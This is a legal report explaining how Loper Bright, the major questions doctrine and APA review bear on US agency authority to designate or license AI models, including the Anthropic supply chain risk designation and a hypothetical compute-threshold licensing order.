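# Loper Bright, the major questions doctrine and US agency authority to designate AI models

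## What an AI model designation is and what a court asks about it

An AI model designation is a formal government decision that places an AI model, the company that makes it, or a whole class of models in a category. It usually carries legal duties. For example, the developer may have to report its tests or get a licence before it exports, or its customers may have to stop using the product. In the United States, a federal agency can impose such duties only under a statute, and agencies have so far relied on statutes about other subjects, such as export control and government purchasing. Courts decide whether those statutes cover AI models, and the Supreme Court has recently changed how they do so. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, where they once had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous one. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022),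 an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must also point to clear authorization from Congress, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine.

### Thresholds, models and companies

A government can draw the category in three ways.

An agency can set a threshold and designate every model that crosses it, including models not yet built. The threshold is usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations. A threshold spares the agency from choosing individual models, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

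A designation can name specific models, as the Commerce Department did with two models in a June 2026 export-control letter. Naming a model is precise, but the designation may become outdated as soon as the developer releases a successor.

A designation can also name a company, and so cover its products whatever their individual properties. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally determined that the Claude models of the AI developer Anthropic posed a "significant supply chain risk". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that his department then ordered its own offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. The department had relied on two procurement statutes. A federal district court in California set aside the designation under one of them on August 27, and a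 federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other on September 25. Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both courts considered the same company and underlying dispute, and much of the difference in outcome came from the statutes' different definitions of "supply chain risk".

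### Rules, orders and executive orders

The wording matters so much because agencies have no inherent powers. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. Neither an agency's expertise in a technology nor the technology's danger gives the agency authority over it.

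An agency mostly exercises its powers through rules and orders. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, defines both. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is a final disposition in any matter other than rulemaking, expressly including licensing. A rule is roughly like a small piece of legislation, and an order is like a judgment about one party.

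A compute threshold therefore fits the definition of a rule, while a decision about one company looks more like an order. However, the words "or particular" in the definition allow a forward-looking statement about a single company to count as a rule too. The distinction matters mainly for procedure. An agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones before it issues most binding rules. The steps for an order depend much more on the statute, and some statutes require a hearing that resembles a trial.

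An executive order is a written directive from the President, often addressed to the agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. So if a President tells the Secretary of Commerce to license powerful models, the Secretary still needs a statute that allows licensing, unless the President has a relevant constitutional power. The next President can generally revoke an executive order.

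The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so plaintiffs cannot use that Act to challenge an executive order directly. But they can ordinarily sue the officials who carry out the order, and a court can set aside any action by those officials that conflicts with the governing statute.

### A hypothetical licensing order

Suppose a Secretary cites a general statute, meaning a law that has a broad purpose and does not mention AI models. The Secretary uses it to list every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and to forbid developers from releasing a listed model without the department's approval.

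This report calls this the licensing order, but under the APA it would be a rule because it would apply to anyone whose model crosses the threshold and would govern future conduct. The approval would be a "license", a term that covers permits, registrations and any "other form of permission". The ban would be a "sanction", which includes any prohibition "affecting the freedom of a person", and the APA counts companies as persons. No Secretary has issued such an order, but it is a useful example because it combines a new technology, an old statute and a power to stop a product from reaching the market.

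### What a court asks under section 706

A developer that sued over the licensing order would rely on section 706 of the APA, which lists six grounds on which a court must set agency action aside. Two apply only to special kinds of proceeding, and a third covers violations of the Constitution. (The California court relied partly on the Constitution in Anthropic's case, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.) The other three concern the agency's power, its procedure and its reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) divides the inquiry the same way.

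A court must set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations". To decide whether the agency had the power to act, the judge interprets the statute independently. The Secretary's view that the old statute covers AI models may persuade the judge, particularly if the department has long experience and has held the view consistently, but it does not bind the judge. Some statutes expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by letting it define a term or regulate as "appropriate". The court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency stayed within it.

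**Procedure.** If the Secretary published the licensing order with no proposal or comment period, a developer could challenge it on that ground alone, unless an exception applied. The court decides without deference whether the agency followed the required steps. Even if the agency did not, the challenger generally has to show that the error did some harm. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court found no harmful error in how three departments had made health-insurance rules, because the challengers had in fact received notice and a chance to comment.

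**Reasons.** A court must also set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found with the choice it made. It fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Developers challenging the licensing order would ask why the threshold is 10^26 operations and not 10^25, and why the Secretary counted operations when tests of dangerous capabilities were available. They would also raise these objections in comments to the agency, because a court can reject an action if the agency leaves a good comment unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on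 hold after concluding that the agency had probably failed to answer one such comment adequately.

Even so, this is the lenient part of the review. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, and they sometimes defer especially to its scientific or technical predictions. A department that built a careful record might well persuade a court that 10^26 was a reasonable threshold. But in court, its lawyers can defend that threshold only with the reasons the department gave when it set it.

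A court could find that the agency followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons for the licensing order, and still set the order aside because the agency had no power to issue it. An agency that skipped a comment period or explained its decision badly can often correct the error, perhaps with the same result. If no statute it administers allows it to license models, only Congress can give it that power. This report is about agency power, and it covers procedure and reasons only where a court relied on them or where they affect what an agency could do next.

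Section 706 also lets a court compel an agency to act, but only to take a discrete step that the law requires. A group that wanted a dangerous model on a list would have to identify such a step. If a statute ordered the Secretary to publish a list by a certain date, a court could enforce the deadline but could not dictate which models went on the list.

### Who can sue, and when

Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency's action and that a favourable ruling would likely relieve. A developer that cannot release its model without approval easily meets this test, but a citizen who merely disagrees with how much the government regulates AI does not.

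The plaintiff must also be challenging a *final* agency action, unless another statute provides for review. The action must mark the end of the agency's decision-making and either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A draft of the licensing order would fail this test. The published version would satisfy it even if no developer had yet asked for approval, because developers would already have to hold back their releases or risk a penalty.

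The default limit for suits against the United States is six years from when the right to sue "first accrues". For decades, most appeals courts that had considered the point counted the six years for a challenge to a rule itself from the date the agency issued it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024). Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, opened in 2018. In 2021 it joined a suit against a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that capped the fees merchants pay on debit-card purchases, arguing that the cap was higher than the statute permitted. The lower courts dismissed the suit as too late because, in their view, the time to sue had run out in 2017, before the store opened. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a plaintiff cannot sue under the APA until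 it suffers an injury, so its six years cannot start before then.

For the licensing order, this means that new challenges could arise indefinitely. If the Secretary issued the order in 2027 and a company founded in 2034 first came under it in 2035, that company could sue until 2041. The decision makes less difference to a company that the government designates by name because, as the Supreme Court noted, the target of an order is injured when the order becomes final. The decision may matter more to that company's customers. Corner Post was not directly regulated either, since the Federal Reserve's rule applied to payment networks and not shops.

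Justice Jackson, in dissent, warned of a "tsunami of lawsuits" against agencies. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) takes a calmer view, noting that late challengers may be allowed to sue but still have to win, and that an earlier ruling upholding the same regulation will count against them. Congress can also set a shorter deadline, and some statutes allow only 60 days from the agency's action, whoever the plaintiff is. A developer that broke the licensing order could normally argue, when the government came to enforce it, that the Secretary never had the power to issue it, though few companies would choose to test the law that way.

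Courts may never rule on whether an agency had the power to make some designations. They will not review a decision that a statute commits to the agency's discretion, which happens when the statute's terms are so broad that a judge has "no law to apply". This exception to judicial review is narrow, but the Supreme Court has applied it to the power of the Director of Central Intelligence to dismiss an employee in "the interests of the United States", and a government lawyer could try a similar argument about a loosely worded security statute. An agency can also withdraw a designation during a lawsuit. At least some appeals courts are more willing to treat a case as moot when a government body backs down than when a private party does, as long as they are satisfied that the agency will not do the same thing again.

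A label with no legal consequence is the hardest kind for a developer to challenge in court. If the Secretary dropped the ban and only published the list, under the heading "models of national security concern", banks and hospitals might cancel their contracts the next day. The developer could show a real loss, but it would struggle to show a final agency action, because the list would not oblige anyone to do anything. Some courts have refused to review agency publications and press releases for similar reasons, and courts often decline to review guidance that does not bind the public. The developer would have a stronger case if another law attached a consequence to the label, for example by barring federal contractors from using any listed model. It could then argue that the listing itself had changed someone's legal rights.

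## Loper Bright: who decides what a statute means

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret an agency's statutes for themselves. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), the source of the earlier rule of deference to agencies. An agency that wants to apply an old statute to AI models must now convince a judge that its reading is the best one. The agency keeps more freedom where Congress has given it discretion, and lawyers have argued since 2024 about which statutory words grant that discretion.

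### The herring case

The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, administers the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976, which governs fishing off the US coast. Under the Act, the plan for a fishery may require boats to carry observers who collect conservation data. The Act makes foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programmes and vessels in the North Pacific cover the cost of their observers, and it caps the fees for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It contains no similar terms for Atlantic herring.

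The agency once paid for observers on herring boats. In 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips taken by boats with certain permits. If the agency picked a trip but did not pay for an observer, the owner had to hire one. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent. Two groups of fishing companies, one of them made up of family businesses, sued in different courts, arguing that the Act did not allow the agency to make them pay for observers.

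Both sides had a respectable argument. Congress had let the agency require observers, and the federal appeals court in Boston reasoned that businesses normally bear the cost of complying with regulation. But Congress had also specified who pays in three settings and left herring out. Judge Walker, who dissented in the appeals court in Washington, thought this omission meant the boat owners should win. His two colleagues found the Act less than "wholly unambiguous" and accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The Boston court also ruled for the agency, finding its reading within "the bounds of the permissible".

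A statute about AI models could easily leave the same gap. Congress might let a department require safety tests of powerful models but forget to provide for the testers' fees.

### From Chevron to the best reading

*Chevron* concerned a Clean Air Act rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued under President Reagan. The Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source instead of counting each machine separately, so a factory could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

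The Supreme Court upheld the rule using a two-step test. A judge first used the normal tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even one the judge would have rejected if no agency were involved. The Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress left an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wanted the agency to resolve it. The agency could also change its reading later.

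The Supreme Court narrowed *Chevron* over the years. Courts usually deferred only if Congress had given the agency power to make binding rules and the agency had used a suitable process, such as notice and comment. Deference did not extend to questions of deep "economic and political significance", an exception closely related to the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court last deferred under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts continued to apply it.

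On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by a 6–3 vote, although Justice Jackson took part in only one of the two joined cases. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section requires deferential review of facts and policy but not of law.

Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress wants agencies to fill the gaps in statutes. He reasoned that a gap may be an accident, or Congress may never have considered the question, and neither shows that it wanted an agency to answer it. The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do, but Roberts replied that judges interpret technical statutes all the time, with help from the parties and from the agency itself. He wrote of a statutory reading that "if it is not the best, it is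 not permissible," so he thought judges should find the best reading of an unclear statute when an agency is a party, as they already do in cases that involve no agency.

The change affects the outcome of a case only when the agency's reading is reasonable but not the best one. For example, a judge might think that an old statute could cover AI models, but that a narrower reading is somewhat better. The department would usually have won that case under *Chevron*, but now it loses. If the judge thinks the department's reading is better, the department wins under either approach.

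The majority also stated that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. A department therefore has to argue that the statute's words covered things like AI from the start, not that their meaning has expanded to include it. Old words sometimes do cover new inventions, as the Supreme Court found in 2025 with home-assembled "ghost guns".

The Court never decided who should pay for the herring observers. It had agreed to hear only the question about *Chevron*, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts.

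### What agencies keep

An agency's reading can still carry weight if it is persuasive. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect, after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been. Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. It may also be especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

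The hypothetical licensing order would do poorly on most of these factors. If the Secretary first announced in 2027 that a statute from the 1970s covers AI models, the reading would be neither old nor consistent. Roberts cited a 1944 case in which the Court declined to follow a wartime price administrator's view on whether a warehouse was a "public utility", noting that the view had "hardly seasoned" into a settled practice. The Secretary's experts might know a great deal about how well a model can plan a cyberattack, but that would not help much in deciding whether a model is a "product".

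Judges also still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices leniently, under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. These are hard to separate from questions of law. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the National Labor Relations Board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees". Roberts treated this as a decision about the circumstances of particular workers, and so not as a precedent for deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the distinction made no sense, because a board that decides whether newsboys are employees is deciding what "employee" means. An agency that calls a particular model "unsafe" is likewise both interpreting the word and applying it to the facts.

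Earlier rulings that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain in force, and a court's deference to the agency is not enough reason to overturn one. This protects many rulings. Kagan counted at least 70 cases in which the Supreme Court had relied on *Chevron* to uphold an agency's reading, and federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 decisions. But she pointed out that the protection does not cover agency readings that nobody had yet challenged. *Corner Post*, which the Court decided three days after *Loper Bright*, made such challenges easier.

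Most importantly for new technologies, Congress can still give an agency discretion, and a judge who finds that it has done so must respect the grant. The Supreme Court listed three forms:

- Congress may let an agency define a particular term. Under one nuclear safety law, for example, companies must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
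- It may let an agency make rules to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme.
- It may use a word that leaves the agency some flexibility, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

The judge still sets the limits of any such grant, including the constitutional ones, and can reject an agency's decision within those limits if it is unreasonable. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), Congress had told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that the EPA acted unreasonably by making that finding without considering the cost.

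### Three clauses for the licensing order

Three invented clauses show how much depends on the wording. Each is part of a hypothetical statute that also lets the Secretary forbid the release of anything the clause covers until the department approves it.

Suppose first that the statute covers "unsafe products". A judge would decide independently what both words mean. A model that customers download looks more like a product than one they can use only through a website, which a judge might call a service. "Unsafe" could cover only injuries from ordinary use, or it could also cover harm that a criminal uses the product to cause. Under *Chevron*, the Secretary could have chosen the broader meaning of each word as long as it was reasonable. The Secretary might now argue that "unsafe" is a flexible word, like "reasonable", but the clause doesn't mention the Secretary's judgment.

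Even if the judge accepted both broad meanings, the licensing order would be hard to defend. It applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary would have to show that all of them are unsafe, and the amount of computation used to train a model is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

The Secretary would have more discretion if the statute covered "such technologies as the Secretary finds essential to national security". AI models are plainly a technology, and Congress would have assigned the finding to a named official. A judge would be slow to second-guess the Secretary's evidence about what a particular model contributes to the country's defence. But the judge would still decide what "essential to national security" means, and in ordinary English it describes something the country needs. A model that is merely dangerous in the wrong hands might not qualify,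 though the Secretary could reply that the country needs to keep such a model away from its enemies. The Secretary could probably list a model the armed forces rely on to defend their networks. Listing the whole class of models above 10^26 operations would be harder to justify, because it might include a model that only generates films.

The widest grant would be a clause that covers any "frontier model, as defined by the Secretary by rule". Congress would be expressly delegating the power to define the term, so a judge could not replace the Secretary's definition with one the judge preferred. The Secretary could set the threshold at 10^26 operations or at a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and could change it later by issuing a new rule. The definition would still have to fit the word "frontier", and one that covered ordinary spam filters would go too far. The Secretary would also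 have the usual duties to take comments and give reasons. A developer could also argue under the nondelegation doctrine that Congress had given the Secretary too little guidance.

Only the frontier-model clause clearly supports the licensing order, and no general statute contains such a clause. Under existing law, the Secretary can rely only on clauses like the other two.

The example also assumed that the Secretary could require approval before release, which might be the main dispute in a real case. Nobody in the herring litigation doubted that the agency could require observers on some boats; the parties disagreed about whether it could also make the owners pay for them. If a statute let the Secretary define "frontier model" but only required developers to report their test results, the Secretary could choose which models were covered but could not require their developers to get a licence.

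### How much the ruling changed

At the oral argument in January 2024, Kagan used AI as an example of what the country would lose. She imagined that Congress had passed a law to regulate AI, and said the law would have gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future". SCOTUSblog reported that she thought Congress would want people who know about AI to fill those gaps. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Weighs Toppling Ruling That Empowers Agencies* described the case as potentially important for AI and cryptocurrency, where regulation was new. In her dissent, Kagan named the rules for AI development among the subjects on which courts would now play "a commanding role".

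Other critics expected damage across the whole government. An article for the American Bar Association claimed that the Court had gutted the administrative state, and the law professor Steve Vladeck predicted that the ruling would destabilize regulation for years. But some lawyers expected much less disruption. Less than a month after the decision, Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024) wrote in *After Chevron* that its significance "should not be overstated". Adrian Vermeule, a law professor, argued that the Court had mostly relabeled *Chevron*, since judges would still leave many questions to agencies but would give delegation as the reason.

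In December 2025, the law professors Hickman and Wildermuth rejected both views in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*. They argue that the Court has moved the boundary between the work of judges and agencies. Under *Chevron*, an agency gained discretion when the words it was interpreting were ambiguous. Now a judge should look at the words that gave the agency its power to act. If Congress gave the agency a specific power, such as defining a named term, the judge should ask only whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. If the agency relied on a general power to make rules for carrying out a statute, the judge should interpret the statute independently, perhaps with some *Skidmore* respect. Hickman and Wildermuth also identify hybrid grants of power, and would review rules made under them as leniently as those made under specific powers.

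Hickman and Wildermuth's proposal would matter in practice for an AI statute. Suppose Congress let the Secretary define "frontier model" and make any rules needed to carry out the Act. A small company takes a listed model, trains it a little further for legal work, and releases the result. The Act has no provision on whether the company needs its own approval. The Secretary could say that a rule on this point only fills up the details, one of the forms of delegation Roberts listed. On their view, the Secretary would be using only the general power to make rules, and a judge would decide what the Act requires.

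Kagan was worried about this kind of gap. Congress can delegate the questions it foresees, but not those it fails to foresee. The majority answered that Congress can always amend the statute. That is true, but amendment could be too slow in a field where developers release new models every few months. A broadly worded delegation would help more, but it would also be more open to constitutional challenge.

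The critics are right that *Loper Bright* weakened the Secretary's position on designations under existing statutes. Before that decision, a department with a plausible reading of an old law could hope to win even if the judge preferred another reading. But the loss is smaller for the most ambitious designations, because *Chevron* already excluded questions of great economic and political significance. Even before 2024, a court might well have put a licensing system for the whole frontier AI industry in that category. *Loper Bright* probably matters more for modest measures, such as a rule that requires developers to keep records about their largest models, because an agency defending one of those could previously have expected deference.

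The ruling may also make results harder to predict. Kagan cited research finding that judges agreed with each other more often when they used *Chevron* than when they interpreted statutes from scratch, and that *Chevron* limited the influence of their politics. Roberts answered that judges who have to defer will tend to agree that the agency wins. He is right that agreement does not make a decision correct, but a developer planning a release would still care whether two courts were likely to read the same statute differently.

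### The courts since 2024

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) expected the largest effects in the lower courts, which had used *Chevron* until it was overruled. It left open whether agencies would lose more often. Some evidence about the *Chevron* years suggested that they would, but judges might offset this by giving more weight to *Skidmore* or by finding more delegations of authority to agencies. Counting wins and losses would not settle the question, because *Chevron* changed the result only when an agency's reading was reasonable but not the best, and a judge who rules for an agency today need not explain whether the old test would have produced the same result.

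In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court said that judges generally review an agency's interpretation of a statute afresh (*de novo*). The case concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to prepare a "detailed" statement about a project's environmental impact. The Court explained that the meaning of "detailed" is a legal question for judges, but that which details belong in a particular statement is mostly a question of fact, on which judges should give the agency substantial deference.

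The same division would help an agency that designates AI models, even without an express delegation. If a statute covered "unsafe products" and a judge had settled what "unsafe" means, the agency could still expect deference when it weighed a particular model's test results. That deference would help it less if it listed models by training compute without testing them.

Lower courts have disagreed about *Skidmore*. In the immigration case *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated *Skidmore* as the replacement for *Chevron* and began by asking whether the agency's interpretation deserved respect. When the full court declined to rehear the case in 2025, Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that the panel had applied "Chevron deference by another name" and should have started with the best reading of the statute.

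Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, side with Bumatay and hope that *Seven County* will stop other courts from following the panel. They are not neutral, since Mulvey was lead counsel in *Loper Bright*. They also expect *Skidmore* respect to shrink into two older rules of interpretation, which give weight to readings that an agency adopted early and has held consistently. If they are right, *Skidmore* will be of almost no help to a department that applies an old statute to AI for the first time. The Ninth Circuit's approach would help the department more, but the weight of a new reading would still depend on the quality of its reasoning.

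The herring rule went back to the lower courts, where, according to Mulvey and Pepson, the litigation has already blurred the line between interpreting a statute and reviewing an agency's use of discretion. The Magnuson-Stevens Act makes this confusion easy because it lets fishery plans include other measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for conservation, and "appropriate" is one of the flexible words Roberts listed. The government can argue that this leaves the question of payment to the agency, while the boat owners can answer that Congress dealt with payment separately, for three named groups, and that a general phrase should not add a fourth. If the Secretary based the licensing order on similar words, developers would look for places in the same statute where Congress had expressly required a licence, and argue that it would have done the same for AI models if it had wanted to.

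## West Virginia v. EPA: when an agency needs clear authorization

An agency can make a reasonable argument from the words of its statute and still lose because the power it claims is too important. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), which concerned coal-fired power plants. The EPA had used broad words in an old statute to change the direction of an industry, and a department would have to do the same to license AI models under existing law.

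### The Clean Power Plan

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit pollution from fixed sources such as factories and power plants. The agency first identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has already been shown to work, taking cost and energy needs into account. It then sets the limit at the level of emissions a plant would produce using that system, but the plant can meet the limit by any method. Section 111(d) applies to existing plants, but only for pollutants that two larger programmes in the Act do not cover. Between 1970 and 2015, the EPA used it for only four pollutants. For acid mist from sulphuric acid factories, for example, the best system was a device that removed the mist.

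The EPA's Clean Power Plan, issued in October 2015 under President Obama, used section 111(d) to limit carbon dioxide from existing coal and gas plants. The EPA thought that making coal plants a little more efficient would achieve too little, so it also counted "generation shifting" as part of the best system. This meant producing less of the country's electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The owner of a coal plant could run it less, invest in cleaner generation, or buy credits from companies that had cut their own emissions. The EPA decided how much shifting was reasonable and projected that coal could supply 27 percent of US electricity by 2030, down from 38 percent in 2014. The resulting limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could have met them without shifting.

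The plan never took effect. Twenty-seven states and many other parties sued on the day the EPA issued it, and the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. The EPA repealed it in 2019, under President Trump, saying that section 111 allows only measures that an individual plant can adopt. A federal appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021. By then the power industry had met the plan's national target without it, and the Biden administration chose to write a new rule instead of reviving the old one. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because the government had not ruled out using generation shifting again. Justice Kagan, in dissent, called the result an advisory opinion because no one was subject to the plan.

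### The two steps

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, set out a two-step inquiry. A court first asks whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power, given the power's history, breadth, and economic and political significance. Most agency actions do not involve such a power, and the court interprets the statute in the usual way. When an action does, the agency needs more than a plausible reading of the statute and must point to "clear congressional authorization".

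Roberts gave several reasons for calling this a major question. Until 2015 the EPA had always based section 111 limits on measures that made the plant itself run more cleanly. Now it was deciding how much coal the whole country should burn, under a provision it had rarely used. The government projected billions of dollars in costs, dozens of coal plant closures and tens of thousands of lost jobs. The EPA had also admitted in a budget request that predicting trends across the electricity system took expertise it had not traditionally needed. And Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme for trading carbon emissions.

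The second step depended on the word "system". Roberts accepted that generation shifting fit the dictionary meaning, but said that almost anything could, and that without context the word was "an empty vessel". The government pointed out that Congress had used the same word for a trading scheme in the Act's acid rain programme. Roberts replied that Congress had itself set the cap for acid rain and allowed trading only as a way to meet it. Under section 111, he reasoned, the EPA would set the cap, and the idea of a trading scheme would not determine its level.

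The Supreme Court held only that Congress had not clearly authorized this system. It did not decide whether a "system" must always be something an individual plant can adopt. A judge looking only for the best reading might have agreed with Kagan, who thought an emissions trading scheme was obviously a system. She complained that the majority did not seriously discuss the meaning of section 111 until page 27 of a 30-page opinion.

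### The signs of a major question

The Court offered no formula for recognizing a major question. In a concurring opinion that Justice Samuel Alito joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch listed signs from earlier cases and warned that the list might be incomplete. A year later, Capozzi's *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine* still described the tests as developing.

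**Economic weight.** In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA had read the term "air pollutant" in a permit programme to include greenhouse gases. The term could have that meaning, but this reading would have given the agency permitting power over millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, unless it changed numerical thresholds that Congress had written into the Act. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule requiring 84 million people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take a weekly test at their own expense.

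Even more money was at stake in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A 2003 law, the HEROES Act, let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid as he "deems necessary" in a national emergency. In 2022 the Secretary relied on the COVID-19 emergency to cancel about $430 billion in student loans. The plan covered 43 million borrowers and would have erased the whole debt of 20 million of them. The Supreme Court ruled against him. The stakes were higher still in the Court's 2026 tariff ruling.

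**Political controversy and failed bills.** In the key early case, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that its power over "drugs" and "devices" covered tobacco products. Its statute required it to ensure that the products it regulated were safe. Cigarettes are not safe, so the agency would have had to ban them or redefine "safe". Congress had also passed several laws on tobacco that gave the FDA no role.

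Roberts went further in *West Virginia* by relying on bills that Congress had not passed. Kagan objected that a bill's failure in 2009 is no evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and that the tobacco decision had relied on laws Congress enacted. Gorsuch answered that failed bills only help show that a question is major and do not settle what the statute means. His distinction is reasonable, but it may not help an agency much, because whether a question is major determines how clear the statute has to be.

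**Novelty.** The Court found it "telling" that OSHA had never imposed anything like the vaccine rule in its half-century. The Secretary of Education had used the HEROES Act before, but mostly for small adjustments, such as letting some students keep overpaid grant money. The department's lawyers concluded in January 2021 that the Secretary could not cancel loans on a mass scale, then reversed themselves shortly before he announced the plan.

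**A mismatch with the agency's job.** In 2021 the Court ended a nationwide ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed during the pandemic. The CDC may take measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease, and people who lose their homes may well spread it. But landlord and tenant law is outside the CDC's field. It is also traditionally a matter for the states, which Gorsuch treats as a further sign that the agency needs clear authorization. Congress had also extended the ban once and then let it lapse. The Court called the statute a "wafer-thin reed" on which to rest such a measure.

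These signs tend to appear together. An agency that stretches an old law to a new subject is usually doing something novel, often outside its normal work, and often because Congress has failed to act. Counting the signs may therefore overstate the separate evidence against the agency.

### The vaccine rule that survived

On the same day it blocked OSHA's rule, the Supreme Court allowed another vaccine mandate by five votes to four in *Biden v. Missouri*, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2022) reports. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required health facilities to vaccinate their staff, with some exemptions, as a condition of receiving money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older people and people on low incomes.

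The Secretary's statute was no more specific about vaccines than OSHA's. According to Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), it let him make rules "necessary to the efficient administration" of his functions. But his rule matched his functions more closely than OSHA's rule matched its own. The Secretary had always attached conditions to this money, many of them to protect patients, and a nurse with COVID-19 can infect the people she is treating. OSHA was supposed to deal with dangers at work, and people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. George Washington University's *Biden v. Missouri; Becerra v. Louisiana* quotes the Court calling the Secretary's mandate a "straightforward and predictable example" of the health and safety rules that Congress had authorized.

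The vaccine mandate was new for the federal programmes, so novelty alone does not defeat an agency's claim of authority. Quimbee's *Biden v. Missouri, Becerra v. Louisiana* notes that the government explained the novelty by arguing that vaccine requirements were common for healthcare workers, and that the Secretary had not needed to impose one because state law already covered other diseases.

This could guide agencies that want to regulate AI. If a department already sets safety conditions for hospitals that receive federal money, requiring them to test an AI model before using it on patients would look similar to its existing rules, but banning the model's release to anyone would look like a new kind of regulation.

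### Three accounts of the doctrine

The justices disagree about why major questions need special treatment, and the reason affects how clear a statute has to be. In *West Virginia*, Roberts relied on both the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what Congress is likely to intend. Gorsuch has developed the constitutional reason, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett has developed the practical one.

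**Gorsuch** starts from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws. Courts already use "clear-statement rules" to protect other constitutional principles. For example, they will not read a law as punishing past conduct, or as exposing a state to lawsuits, unless Congress has made that plain. Gorsuch sees the major questions doctrine as another such rule and traces it to an 1897 case about railway prices. On his account, a judge could think the agency has the better reading of a law and still rule against it because that reading is not clear enough.

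He also says that a judge deciding whether authorization is clear should look at where the provision sits in the statute, how old the statute is and what problem it addressed, how the agency has read it before, and whether the power fits the agency's mission. Roberts used much the same evidence to decide whether the question was major. If an agency claims a new power under an old statute, those facts may therefore count against it at both steps.

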